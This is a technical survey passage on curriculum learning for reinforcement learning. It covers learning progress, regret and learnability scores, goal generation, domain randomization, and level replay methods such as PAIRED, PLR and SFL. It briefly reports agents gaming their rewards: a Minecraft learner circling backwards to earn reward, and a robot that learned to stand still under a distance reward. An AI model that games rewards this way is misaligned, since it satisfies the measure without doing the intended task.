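Prediction gain is the fall in a network's loss on training data x after it trains on x. This loss tends to fall even if x is random. Graves and colleagues showed that the expected prediction gain is the true progress plus a term that grows with the variance of the gradient, so the measure favours noisy tasks. Measuring the fall on a fresh batch from the same task removes this bias but makes individual measurements noisier.

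In one experiment, Graves and colleagues trained networks to read a sequence of random bits and write it out a given number of times. The length and the number of repeats each ranged from 1 to 13, which made 169 tasks, with 13 repeats of length 13 as the target. Networks that trained only on the target failed to learn it. With the best curriculum, which measured progress by the growth in the network's complexity, networks learned it about twice as fast as with uniform sampling, averaged over ten runs. Prediction gain gave a smaller speed-up. Some of the other measures did much worse than uniform sampling, which Graves and colleagues called "a surprisingly strong benchmark". They suggested that uniform sampling does well because the tasks on which the network is improving fastest dominate the gradient anyway.

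Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, used a simpler bandit. It keeps a running average Q of the progress on each task. After practice on task a, it updates the average by

Q(a) ← α · r + (1 − α) · Q(a)

where r is the change in score since the last practice on that task and α, 0.1 in their addition experiments, determines how quickly old results lose influence. The bandit then favours the tasks with the largest absolute value |Q|. If the solve rate on the mastered exercise drops from 0.98 to 0.90, its progress is −0.08. A rule that rewards only improvement would ignore it, but by absolute value it ties with the newly learnable exercise, so the learner practises it again before forgetting more. When Matiisen and colleagues taught a network to add numbers of up to nine digits, using the absolute value improved almost every version of their method.

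They also trained a learner to cross mazes in the video game Minecraft, with five stages from a single room to four rooms separated by walls and lava. The learner made no progress when trained only on the last stage and slow progress when the stages were sampled uniformly. The bandit did about as well as a hand-tuned schedule of two million steps. These results come from three runs per method. In the first room the learner could earn almost as much by circling backwards as by looking for the target, and the researchers discarded runs in which a penalty for moving backwards failed to stop this.

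Even an exact measure of progress can lead to poor choices. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* gives three conditions that together make it optimal to always pick the task with the most immediate progress. All tasks must matter equally, practising one must not immediately affect performance on the others, and practising one must not change how much the learner can gain from later practice. The second condition clearly failed in the bit-copying experiment, because the loss fell on many tasks that the curriculum was not concentrating on.

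Past progress is also zero for every task the learner has never solved, whether the task is impossible or the learner is about to succeed. Portelas and colleagues cite a proof that maximising progress is optimal if learning curves are concave, meaning that each further unit of practice improves performance less than the one before. A task whose score stays at zero for a long time before the first success doesn't have such a curve. This is one reason bandits still choose some tasks at random.

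### Regret

Regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the learner's own. With all-or-nothing rewards, it equals p* − p. It is zero for the impossible exercise and the coin toss, and highest for the newly learnable exercise. If every task is perfectly solvable, regret is the same as error, which explains why error worked for Rutherford and colleagues once they had removed the unsolvable levels.

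The drawback is that p* is usually unknown, because finding it means solving the task as well as possible. Practical methods therefore estimate regret, and Rutherford and colleagues found that two common estimates don't track it well. Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, use an estimate for language models that needs no extra rollouts. They treat a problem as solvable if at least one of n attempts succeeds:

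regret ≈ 1[s ≥ 1] − s/n

where s is the number of successes and the first term is 1 if there are any and 0 otherwise. With eight attempts, the newly learnable exercise has an average estimate of 0.47, because in 43% of cases all eight attempts fail and the estimate is zero. The half-solved exercise averages 0.50, which reverses their order under true regret, and so does the coin toss.

Even exact regret doesn't show whether the learner is ready for a task. A solvable problem that the learner never solves has the maximum regret of 1, yet GRPO gets no learning signal from it.

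### Disagreement

All the scores so far require someone or something to mark the answers. Disagreement among the learner's own answers does not. One simple measure is the chance that two attempts give different answers,

1 − Σ q_a²

where q_a is the share of attempts that give answer a. If only two answers are possible, this equals 2p(1 − p), twice the learnability. *VI-CuRL* (2026) uses a related quantity, the model's confidence, to select prompts in domains where no verifier is available.

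When a problem has more than two possible answers, disagreement among a model's answers no longer tracks learnability. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times has zero disagreement, just as if it had mastered the problem. If it gives eight different wrong answers, disagreement is high although the solve rate may be zero.

The coin toss also keeps its high score if the model predicts heads on half the tosses. Comparing the predictions of several separately trained models avoids this, provided that each model predicts the average outcome and not a single one. Portelas and colleagues explain that these predictions differ at first but converge to the same average with enough data, so the learner stops seeking out random events. The drawback is having to train several models.

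### Noisy and outdated estimates

The solve rates in the table are exact, but a real curriculum has to estimate them from a few attempts. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, start from the variance of a solve rate measured over N independent attempts:

p(1 − p)/N

If a learner solves a task half the time, a success rate measured over eight attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.18. The measured rate will be 25% or lower, or 75% or higher, in 29% of cases.

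Learning progress is even noisier, because it is the difference between two noisy measurements. If each measurement of the coin toss uses eight attempts, the measured solve rate rises or falls by 0.20 on average, although the true change is zero. True progress on the newly learnable exercise is only 0.08, so taking the absolute value of each change would send the learner to the coin toss. Most of the bandits that Matiisen and colleagues tested average the changes before taking the absolute value, so rises and falls largely cancel.

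A small sample can also rule out a useful task. Plugging zero successes in eight attempts into p(1 − p) gives zero, and a curriculum that trusts this number may never try the task again. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) instead estimates the solve rate as (c + 1)/(n + 2) for c successes in n attempts, which is never exactly 0 or 1. This is the average of a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible solve rate is after the attempts. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) averages learnability itself over such a distribution. With a = c + 1 and b = n − c + 1, the average is

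ab / ((a + b)(a + b + 1))

This gives about 0.08 for a task with no successes in eight attempts, 0.17 for one the learner has never tried, and 0.23 for one with four successes in eight.

More attempts reduce the noise but take more compute. Foster and colleagues drew four times as many questions as they needed, let the model attempt each eight times and trained on the quarter with the highest measured learnability. With PPO, this quadrupled the number of rollouts but lengthened a training step only from 220 to 280 seconds, because the updates took most of the time.

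Reusing old attempts costs nothing, but they describe an earlier version of the learner. Kim and colleagues compromise by shrinking the old counts before adding new ones. With S successes in N new attempts,

a ← λa + S,  b ← λb + N − S

and the estimated solve rate is a/(a + b), starting from a = b = 1. Suppose the model fails all eight attempts on one pass through the data and succeeds twice on the next. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.18, compared with 0.25 from the new attempts alone. The old results make the estimate steadier but pull it towards the past, so it is more accurate only if the learner changes slowly enough. Kim and colleagues use it to compute advantages, but a curriculum faces the same trade-off. Faro and colleagues deal with outdated scores by adding a bonus that grows with the time since the last practice, so that the learner returns to neglected difficulty levels.

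A separate model can also predict solve rates for prompts that the learner hasn't tried recently. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) notes that separate estimates for each prompt may not share information between prompts and may lag behind the changing policy. However, a predicted solve rate of 0.5 can be ambiguous, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) explains. If a predictor cannot distinguish a question that the learner always solves from one that it never solves, it will predict 0.5 for both, although neither gives GRPO any signal. *Goldilocks RL* therefore trains its selector to predict the spread of rewards within a group, which is zero for both questions.

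## Adapting goals, starting states and simulator settings

Scoring tasks one by one works for a pool of a few thousand. A simulator with adjustable settings defines far more, because a robot can start anywhere in a maze and gravity can take any value in a range. For such families of tasks, a curriculum can instead adjust the settings as the learner improves.

### Starting near the goal

Many robot tasks give a reward only on completion, and an untrained policy almost never earns it. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by changing where each attempt begins. In one of their simulated tasks, an arm with seven joints has to slide a ring down a tight-fitting peg. If the ring starts almost at the bottom, random movements sometimes finish the job. The method works outwards from there:

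1. Begin with one state in which the task is already complete.
2. From the current starting states, take 50 random actions at a time and collect the states that the arm passes through. Pick 200 of these as new starting states and add 100 old ones, so that the learner does not forget them.
3. Train the policy from these states and record how often it succeeds from each.
4. Keep the states with a success rate between 10% and 90%, and return to step 2.

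Random actions produce only states that the arm can physically reach, whereas random changes to its joint angles could put it inside the peg.

The control learner trained on starting states drawn uniformly from the whole area around the goal. It succeeded about 10% of the time on the ring task and 2% of the time on a second task, inserting and turning a key, and only when it started very close to the goal. The reverse curriculum produced policies that also succeeded from far away. The control learner did worse even though it had trained on the same uniform distribution of starting states used in the final test.

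Another version expanded from all recent starting states, regardless of their success rates. It learned more slowly than the full method but still beat uniform sampling in all four environments, with five seeds each. Working backwards therefore helps even without learner feedback, though feedback makes learning faster.

The method needs a simulator that can reset to any state, and random actions must be able to lead from the goal back to the starting states. For example, random movements of a robot arm can pull a ring off a peg, but they can't reassemble a broken glass.

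### Generating goals of intermediate difficulty

A curriculum can also keep the starting state fixed and change the goal. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017), a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk to any requested point in a U-shaped maze. After each round of training, the method identifies the goals that the robot reached in 10% to 90% of attempts. It then trains a pair of networks, called Goal GAN, to produce more goals like them.

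The generator G turns random numbers z into a goal. The discriminator D learns to give suitable goals a score of 1, and to give both unsuitable goals and the generator's own goals a score of −1. It minimises

E_g[y_g(D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y_g)(D(g) + 1)²] + E_z[(D(G(z)) + 1)²]

while the generator minimises E_z[D(G(z))²], which pushes the scores of its goals towards 0, halfway between the two. Ordinary training of such networks uses only examples to imitate. The term with 1 − y_g adds examples to avoid. The robot practises on a mix of two thirds new goals and one third old ones, and the cycle repeats.

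Over ten seeds, the robot learned faster with Goal GAN than with goals drawn uniformly, most of which were impossible or still out of reach. Rewarding the robot for getting closer to the goal did not solve the problem, because it learned to stand still. Learning was slower when the generator imitated every attempted goal regardless of its label, so the success rates contributed to the gain.

Only about 20% of the goals in training were of suitable difficulty. As an upper bound, Florensa and colleagues also drew goals uniformly and kept only those of suitable difficulty. This took orders of magnitude more attempts and did only slightly better. Narvekar and colleagues report that a later method, which adds a network to predict whether the learner can reach a proposed goal, was more stable and effective than Goal GAN on complex tasks.

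Choosing goals by a fixed range of success rates, like choosing them by learnability, cannot rule out goals where success depends on luck. Florensa and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that some policy can reliably reach every reachable goal.

### Following learning progress across continuous settings

Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, replaced the band with learning progress. Their learner is a simulated two-legged walker on a track full of stumps, and the settings are the average height of the stumps and the space between them. Since the walker almost never sees exactly the same settings twice, the method compares each attempt with the most similar earlier one:

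ALP = |r_new − r_old|

Here r_new is the total reward on the new track, r_old is the reward on the track with the nearest settings, and ALP stands for absolute learning progress.

The method, ALP-GMM, regularly fits a Gaussian mixture model to the last 250 pairs of settings and ALP values. The model describes these points as two to ten overlapping clouds. To choose the next track, ALP-GMM picks a cloud with probability proportional to its average ALP and draws settings from it. One track in five is completely random, so that the method can find progress elsewhere.

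Over 32 seeds, walkers trained with ALP-GMM for 20 million steps mastered an average of 39.6% of the test tracks, compared with 18.2% for walkers trained with random settings. Two older methods based on learning progress reached 32% and 33%, so most of the gain over random settings comes from using learning progress at all. Raising the maximum stump height from 3 to 5 added many impossible tracks, but ALP-GMM still reached 34.3%, compared with 12.6% for random settings.

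The benefit of a curriculum depended on the walker's body. A large four-legged walker mastered nearly every track when trained on random settings, leaving no room for a curriculum to help. For a walker with short legs, which found most tracks impossible, a hand-made schedule did best because its designers knew which tracks were easy. With the standard walker, that schedule led for the first ten million steps, then fell behind because it had moved on to tracks the walker could not master, and the walker forgot the easier ones.

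ALP-GMM takes the absolute value of each difference before averaging, so it would count the random variation in coin-toss results as progress. The impossible tracks caused less trouble because the walker's results on them were consistently poor.

### Widening the ranges of a simulator

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained a policy for a real robot hand entirely in simulation. No simulation matches a real hand exactly. The usual remedy, domain randomization, varies friction, gravity, object size and other properties during training so that the policy learns to cope with differences. Engineers normally set the ranges of these properties manually, but automatic domain randomization (ADR) widens them during training.

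Each setting λ_i has a lower limit L_i and an upper limit H_i, and the simulator draws its value uniformly between them. At first both limits equal a value that the team measured or calibrated. ADR then repeats these steps:

1. Choose one setting at random and fix it at one of its two limits. Draw all the other settings from their ranges.
2. Run the policy and record its number of successes for that limit.
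3. After enough runs at that limit, average the results. If the average is above a high threshold, move the limit outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards.

Most training data comes from ordinary draws, without a setting fixed at its limit. The team measured the width of the ranges by the entropy per setting,

(1/d) Σ log(H_i − L_i)

where d is the number of settings. As long as no range narrows, this satisfies Bengio and colleagues' definition of a curriculum. By the end of training on the cube, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

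The table shows the average number of successes over ten trials on the real hand. A success is one turn of a block or, for the Rubik's cube, one rotation of a face or flip of the whole cube. Each trial ended after at most 50 successes. The policies in the first two columns had the same training time and hyperparameters.

| Task | Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | ADR, two weeks | ADR, longer and larger run |
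|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a block | 2.7 | 13.3 | 32.0 |
| Rubik's cube | 1.8 | 3.8 | 26.8 |

The hand-chosen ranges came from an earlier project, and the team did not retune them after changing the hand and the simulator. In that project, a policy trained with these ranges averaged 18.8 successes at turning a block, more than ADR achieved in two weeks. The comparison therefore shows that ADR removes the need to retune the ranges, but not that it beats ranges tuned for the current hardware.

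Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether widening the ranges gradually matters, or only their final width. They took the ranges that ADR had reached at four points in training and trained new policies from scratch with each set of ranges held fixed. The policy trained with ADR reached high performance in simulation much sooner than any of these, and policies with wider fixed ranges learned more slowly. This is better evidence for the curriculum than the results on the real hand, because the fixed-range policies also used ranges that ADR found.

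In ten trials, the best policy completed a full scramble of the cube twice and half a scramble six times. A full scramble is as hard as solving the cube. An ordinary program worked out the moves, and sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the hand never completed a full scramble. The policy trained for months on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, while the team changed the network and the simulator. No policy with manually chosen ranges trained on that scale, so it is unknown how much ADR contributed to the final result.

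### Difficulty levels for language models

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) applied a similar rule to language models. They built 400 environments by hand, each with a program that generates problems, a verifier and a difficulty level. In the sorting environment, for example, a higher level means a longer list of numbers. The model must solve the problem in text without running code, while the verifier can run a program to check the answer.

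Each environment has its own range of levels, from ℓ to h, both starting at 0. RLVE draws a level uniformly from the range and generates a problem. It counts the attempts b and the correct answers a at the top level only. Once b is large enough, it applies the rule

if a/b ≥ 0.9, then h ← h + 1

and starts counting again. When the range exceeds a maximum width, ℓ rises as well, so the easiest problems drop out. Unlike ADR, RLVE has no rule for making an environment easier again.

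To test the rule, Zeng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on sorting and, separately, on multiplication. With difficulty levels fixed at 0 to 1, the model soon solved every problem, and the share of prompts with mixed results fell to zero. With levels 0 to 100, most problems were too hard and the model learned slowly. The adaptive range did as well as or better than a fixed range of 0 to 20, which matched the test distribution exactly, an advantage no one would have in practice.

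They then trained four models on 256 environments together and tested them on 50 others. Adaptive levels consistently beat a fixed range of 0 to 20. But after 400 steps no environment had gone above level 12, so at least 8 of the 21 fixed levels, or 38% of the problems, were harder than any in the adaptive run. A stricter control would have fixed each environment at the levels it eventually reached, as Akkaya and colleagues did with ADR. The experiment shows that one range doesn't suit every environment, but not how much it helps to raise the level gradually.

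RLVE's best-known result is weaker evidence about adaptation. Training on all 400 environments raised a model's average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points, while further training on its original data added 0.49 points and used more than three times the compute. But the model had already stopped improving on the original data, and RLVE supplied new problems as well as adaptive levels, so variety alone could account for much of the gain. When Zeng and colleagues increased the number of environments from 1 to 4, 16 and 256, with adaptive levels throughout, accuracy on unseen environments rose each time.

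Systems from 2026 use variations of the rule. *TRON* (2026) applies it to 520 environments for visual reasoning and bases each promotion on the latest 32 attempts at the current level. All-correct and all-wrong groups do not enter the policy update but still count towards promotion.

*Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the level d move in both directions:

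d ← clip(d + β(acc − τ), 0, D)

where acc is the latest success rate, τ the target rate, β the size of the adjustment and D the highest level. The clip keeps d between 0 and D. With β = 2 and τ = 0.5, six successes in eight attempts raise the level by 0.5, and two successes lower it by the same amount. The level therefore settles where the model succeeds about half the time and learnability is highest. RLVE waits for 90% at its top level, where zero-variance groups are much more common.

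### Poor settings and exhausted ranges

All these methods depend on people to supply useful settings. ALP-GMM worked well even in an environment where two of the twelve settings were useless, changing only the colour of the obstacles. But no method can adjust a property that the designers left out. In *Meta Automatic Curriculum Learning*, Portelas, Romac and colleagues (2020) add that when the space of settings is large, a curriculum needs either costly expert knowledge or a lot of time to find tasks of suitable difficulty. They shorten the search by reusing curricula from earlier learners with similar abilities.

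Zeng and colleagues used expert knowledge to build the environments for RLVE. They designed the levels so that a model that can solve a harder problem can also solve the easier ones. For instance, a model that can sort eleven numbers can sort ten by adding a number smaller than all the others. They also tried having language models build the environments, but in 2025 these environments often had ambiguous instructions, unreliable generators or fragile verifiers.

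A setting may also fail to track difficulty. In the stump experiment, tracks with very wide or very narrow gaps were easier than those in between. A range that started at wide gaps and expanded only after success could get stuck at the medium gaps and never reach the easy narrow ones. ALP-GMM does not assume any order, so it can find both easy regions. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) describes a similar problem in tasks that combine text and images. Designers often grade these tasks by size, although the difficulty may come from a specific weakness in how the model handles images. For language models, Faro and colleagues search over combinations of a generator's settings and favour those with high estimated regret, which avoids relying on a single order of difficulty.

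Finally, the learner can exhaust the range of difficulty levels. *Learning Design Taste* temporarily retires an environment if its level stays at the maximum for five steps, its success rate stays at zero for five steps, or its level stops rising over ten steps. RLVE sets no maximum, but a generator can produce ever longer lists to sort without teaching anything new. This may be why adding environments helped even though each one could already supply unlimited problems. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model eventually exhausts any fixed set of generators, so they train a model to write new environments.

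## Generating and replaying levels by estimated regret

A curriculum can widen the range of a setting such as gravity or stump height, but a maze has no single setting that makes it harder. Any square may hold a wall, and moving one wall can make an easy maze hard or cut off the goal. For environments like this, one program can design whole levels for another to practise on. The curriculum then depends on what the designing program is rewarded for.

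### A game between a generator and a learner

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) named this problem *unsupervised environment design* (UED). Developers supply an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls and the goal. A generator sets these parameters to make the levels that the learner trains on. Let U_θ(π) be the expected return of policy π on level θ.

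Domain randomization, the simplest generator, draws θ at random, independently of the learner. Random blocks seldom form corridors, so few of its levels resemble real mazes. A *minimax* generator is rewarded for lowering U_θ(π), and the surest way to do that is to wall in the goal. The learner then fails whatever it does and learns nothing, while the generator's reward is already at its maximum.

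A third kind of generator earns the learner's regret,

Regret_θ(π) = U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π)

where π*_θ is the best policy for that level. Regret is zero on impossible levels, such as a maze with a walled-in goal, and on levels that the learner has mastered. The generator therefore gains only from solvable levels that the learner handles badly, and as the learner masters the simple ones, it has to find harder ones.

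The learner's loss is the generator's gain, so the game has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. At equilibrium the learner's policy minimises its worst-case regret:

π ∈ argmin_π′ max_θ Regret_θ(π′)

For tasks with clear success and failure, Dennis and colleagues prove that the minimax-regret policy succeeds on every solvable level if two conditions hold. First, some policy succeeds on all of those levels. Second, every success earns between S_min and S_max, every failure earns between F_min and F_max, and the gap S_min − F_max is larger than either range. Failing on even one solvable level then means a regret of at least the gap, whereas a policy that succeeds on every solvable level has a smaller regret everywhere. For example, if successes earn 0.6 to 1 and failures earn 0, the regret is at least 0.6 for failing on a solvable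 level and at most 0.4 for a slow success. If a slow success earned only 0.1, the theorem would not apply.

The guarantee holds only at equilibrium, and Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that nothing ensures training reaches equilibrium. The guarantee also requires the exact regret, which practical algorithms have to estimate.

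### POET and its pairs of levels and learners

An earlier method made harder levels without computing regret. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses, with one walker for each course. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) describes the algorithm as three steps:

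1. At regular intervals, select courses whose walker scores above a minimum, and make new courses by randomly changing them.
2. Train each walker on its own course.
3. Test every walker on every course. If a walker from elsewhere beats the one paired with a course, a copy of it takes over.

The third step lets a skill learned on one course become the starting point for another. POET solved many courses that neither direct training nor a curriculum leading straight to the target course could solve, which suggests that training on less directly related courses helps.

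However, POET produces a population of specialists, while UED aims for one learner that can handle any level. Dennis and colleagues also criticise the computation needed to test every walker on every course, the hand-picked score threshold, and the lack of tests on unfamiliar courses. *Enhanced POET* (2020) adds that the original obstacle courses were a limited domain and that no general measure of open-ended progress existed.

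### PAIRED and the gap between two learners

Dennis and colleagues' own algorithm, PAIRED, estimates regret by training a second learner. The main learner is the *protagonist* and the second is the *antagonist*. In each round, the generator designs a level and both learners attempt it several times. The estimate is

regret ≈ max(antagonist's returns) − mean(protagonist's returns)

The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this gap, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. The generator gets no reward when both learners fail, whether the level is impossible or just too hard for them so far. This keeps the levels close to what at least one of them can do.

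Estimating regret as the antagonist's maximum return minus the protagonist's mean return favours levels where success depends on luck. If each learner calls four fair coin tosses, scoring 1 for a correct call and 0 otherwise, the antagonist is right at least once with probability 15/16. The estimated regret then averages 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44, although no policy could do better on average than the protagonist's.

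In the original experiments, protagonists trained with PAIRED did better on unfamiliar mazes than those trained on random or minimax levels. Later researchers had trouble getting good results from PAIRED. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the generator has to set more than 169 parameters of a maze before it receives any reward, while both learners keep changing. The generator often settles on a narrow set of designs.

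A worse failure occurred in a car-racing simulator. The protagonist fell far behind the antagonist on the generator's early tracks and never caught up. The tracks then became very simple, because a simple track that only the antagonist could drive still produced a large gap between the two. After five million steps, the protagonist still could not drive around a plain loop, even though it had trained on high-regret levels throughout.

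Mediratta and colleagues reduced these problems by rewarding the generator and the learners for more varied behaviour and by training the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. With such changes, PAIRED matched or beat the replay methods that had previously outperformed it.

### Prioritized level replay

Replay methods draw levels at random and keep the useful ones, so they do not need to train a generator. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) assumes only that the simulator can rebuild each level from an identifier, such as a random seed. At the start of each episode, the method (PLR) either draws a new level or replays one from a buffer of earlier levels. The learner trains on the level, and PLR updates the level's score.

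The score uses the value network V, which PPO trains to predict the return from each state. The prediction error at step t is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward and γ discounts later rewards. PLR combines the errors from step t onwards, with a factor λ that gives later errors less weight, and averages the absolute values over the T steps of the episode:

A_t = Σ_(k≥t) (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k,  S = (1/T) Σ_t |A_t|

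Jiang and colleagues argue that this score is high for levels at the frontier of the learner's abilities. The network soon predicts failure correctly on a level that the learner always fails, so the errors are small. When the learner has just begun to solve a level, returns keep changing and the predictions are often wrong. By the same logic, levels decided by luck would keep a high score, because no network can predict their results.

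The probability of replaying level i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · h(S_i)^(1/β) / Σ_j h(S_j)^(1/β) + ρ · (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j)

Here h(S_i) is 1 divided by the level's rank, with the highest score ranked first, and β controls how strongly rank counts. The second term measures *staleness*, where c is the current episode number and C_i is the episode in which the level was last sampled. Each score describes the learner at that earlier episode, so PLR returns to levels it hasn't sampled recently to update their scores. ρ sets the balance between the two terms. The table shows a buffer of three levels with ρ = 0.3 and β = 1.

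| Rank by score | Episodes since last played | First fraction | Second fraction | Replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The lowest-ranked level comes up more often than the second because it has waited twice as long.

Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Learners trained on 200 levels of each game and then played unseen ones. Compared with drawing the training levels uniformly, PLR significantly improved the results in 10 of the 16 games, over ten runs each.

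### Robust replay and small edits

Ordinary PLR also trains the learner on each new random level. The robust version, from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), only scores new levels and trains the learner only on replayed ones. If the buffer is full, a new level replaces the one with the lowest replay probability if the new level's score is higher. Because the learner no longer trains on random levels that were not selected for replay, the minimax-regret guarantee applies again if the scores equal the true regret. The drawback is that attempts on new levels do not contribute to training.

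PLR can find only levels that random sampling produces. In 2022 Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced ACCEL, which also makes small random edits to levels it has recently replayed, such as moving an object. It scores the edited levels and adds the highest-scoring ones to the buffer. A slightly harder version of a useful level is often useful too, so complexity can build up over many edits.

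The benefit is clearest where random levels are mostly impossible. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) generated instructions together with the rooms where learners had to carry them out. Random pairs are often impossible, such as an instruction to open a red door when there are no doors. Learners trained on random pairs solved almost none of the test problems. Those trained with Robust PLR or ACCEL did far better. The two methods were about equal on average, but ACCEL was ahead on the hardest problems. ACCEL achieved similar results even when every initial problem had a single room, one object and a one-step instruction, so that all the complexity came from edits.

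### How well the estimates track regret

Most replay methods after the original PLR use one of two scores as an estimate of regret. Rutherford and colleagues examined both in *No Regrets*. *Positive value loss* (PVL) uses the same A_t as PLR but counts only positive values:

PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(A_t, 0)

*Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) compares the network's predictions with R_max, the highest return the learner has ever obtained on the level:

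MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(o_t))

where o_t is what the learner observes at step t. Neither formula includes the best achievable return. Suppose a learner always solves a maze for a return of 1, but its value network predicts 0.7 throughout. The true regret is zero, yet MaxMC is 0.3, and so is PVL if neither γ nor λ discounts later steps.

Rutherford and colleagues tested the scores in JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot navigates around obstacles using laser distance readings. Using the best learner trained with PLR and MaxMC, they collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate p from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, p(1 − p), and correlated slightly with the success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many levels the learner had already solved scored as highly as levels at the frontier. They suspect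 that the value network predicts poorly because the robot sees only part of its surroundings.

The buffers' contents are stronger evidence than these correlations. The table gives averages over training, from three seeds. Its last two rows describe Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL).

| Levels | Success rate | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, scored by PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
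| PLR buffer, scored by MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL buffer, scored by PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL buffer, scored by MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Random candidates for SFL | 69% | 0.01 |
| Levels that SFL selected | 59% | 0.22 |

The levels in the PLR and ACCEL buffers were hardly more learnable than random ones. Success rates were higher on the buffered levels, perhaps partly because PLR and ACCEL avoid impossible levels.

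SFL measures learnability directly. In JaxNav it works as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels and let the current policy play each for 2,000 steps, without updating it.
2. Calculate the success rate p on each level and keep the 100 levels with the highest p(1 − p).
3. Train on levels drawn uniformly from these 100 for 50 updates, then start again.

In other domains, part of each training batch can consist of random levels.

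### Testing on the worst levels

Researchers usually test UED methods on a few hand-designed levels, which are arbitrary and give little information about the worst case. Rutherford and colleagues instead used the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure of how bad the worst outcomes are. They drew 10,000 random solvable levels, let the trained policy attempt each ten times, and selected the α% with the lowest success rates. They then reran the policy on these levels and reported its average success rate. Reusing the first results would make the score too low, because some levels may be selected only because the policy was unlucky on them. At α = 1% the score covers the policy's 100 worst levels, and at α = 100% it is the ordinary average.

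The comparison with plain random levels covered four domains:

- In JaxNav with one robot, all methods had similar averages, but SFL did better on the worst levels over a wide range of α.
- With four robots, PLR and ACCEL failed to beat random levels, and SFL beat them all.
- In Minigrid, a standard set of grid mazes, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed levels, while SFL was clearly best on the worst random ones.
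- In XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals also vary, SFL beat both PLR and random levels. ACCEL does not apply there because the tasks come from a fixed database.

Each result comes from five or ten seeds. The researchers tuned PPO for random levels and gave PLR and ACCEL more tuning runs than SFL, which favours the baselines. They also reduced the number of SFL updates in two domains to compensate for the time it spends scoring levels. They did not do this with four robots, where an SFL run took about 25 hours and an ACCEL run took 18 on the same hardware, so that result is less secure. SFL is practical largely because these simulators can run thousands of levels in parallel. In a slow simulator, running 5,000 trial levels could take more time than it saves.

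The 1 − p score is close to true regret if every level is solvable, so it served as a control to test whether the fault lay in regret itself or in the estimates. With solvable levels only, it was the one method to match SFL on both the worst levels and the hand-designed ones. Maximising regret therefore works in JaxNav if one can measure it. The practical methods still have a problem because they cannot identify impossible levels in advance, and the result may not hold in environments where no single policy can solve every level.

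SFL's advantage comes only partly from leaving out levels that the learner always or never solves. When Rutherford and colleagues gave the same score to every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1, this performed worse than learnability but better than PLR or ACCEL. Another score also left out both extremes but favoured levels that the learner almost always solves, and it performed significantly worse in JaxNav.

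### Regret that cannot fall

Even exact regret can lead to poor training if the learner cannot remove part of it. Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with T-shaped mazes, in which the goal is at the end of either the left or the right arm and the learner cannot see which. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong arm earns −1. The best policy for any one maze goes to the correct arm and earns 1. The learner can only guess, so its average return is 0 and its regret is 1, however long it trains.

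Suppose the generator can also make ordinary mazes, where the learner earns 0.9 for success and 0 for failure. Their regret is at most 0.9, so a generator that maximises regret will choose only T-mazes. The learner then stops improving on ordinary mazes. This still satisfies the minimax-regret guarantee, because the worst-case regret is 1 whether or not the learner can solve an ordinary maze. Scoring levels by learnability would not help, since guessing in a T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the T-maze the maximum score of 0.25.

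Beukman and colleagues' algorithm, ReMiDi, finds a minimax-regret policy and then continues on the remaining levels:

1. Train on the levels with the highest regret until regret stops falling or a fixed training budget runs out.
2. Set those levels aside, along with any others that look identical to the learner.
3. Repeat with the remaining levels, but update the policy only in situations that could not have occurred on the levels already set aside.

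The third step prevents later training from undoing what the policy learned earlier. In theory, each repetition keeps the worst-case guarantee and never raises the worst regret among the remaining levels.
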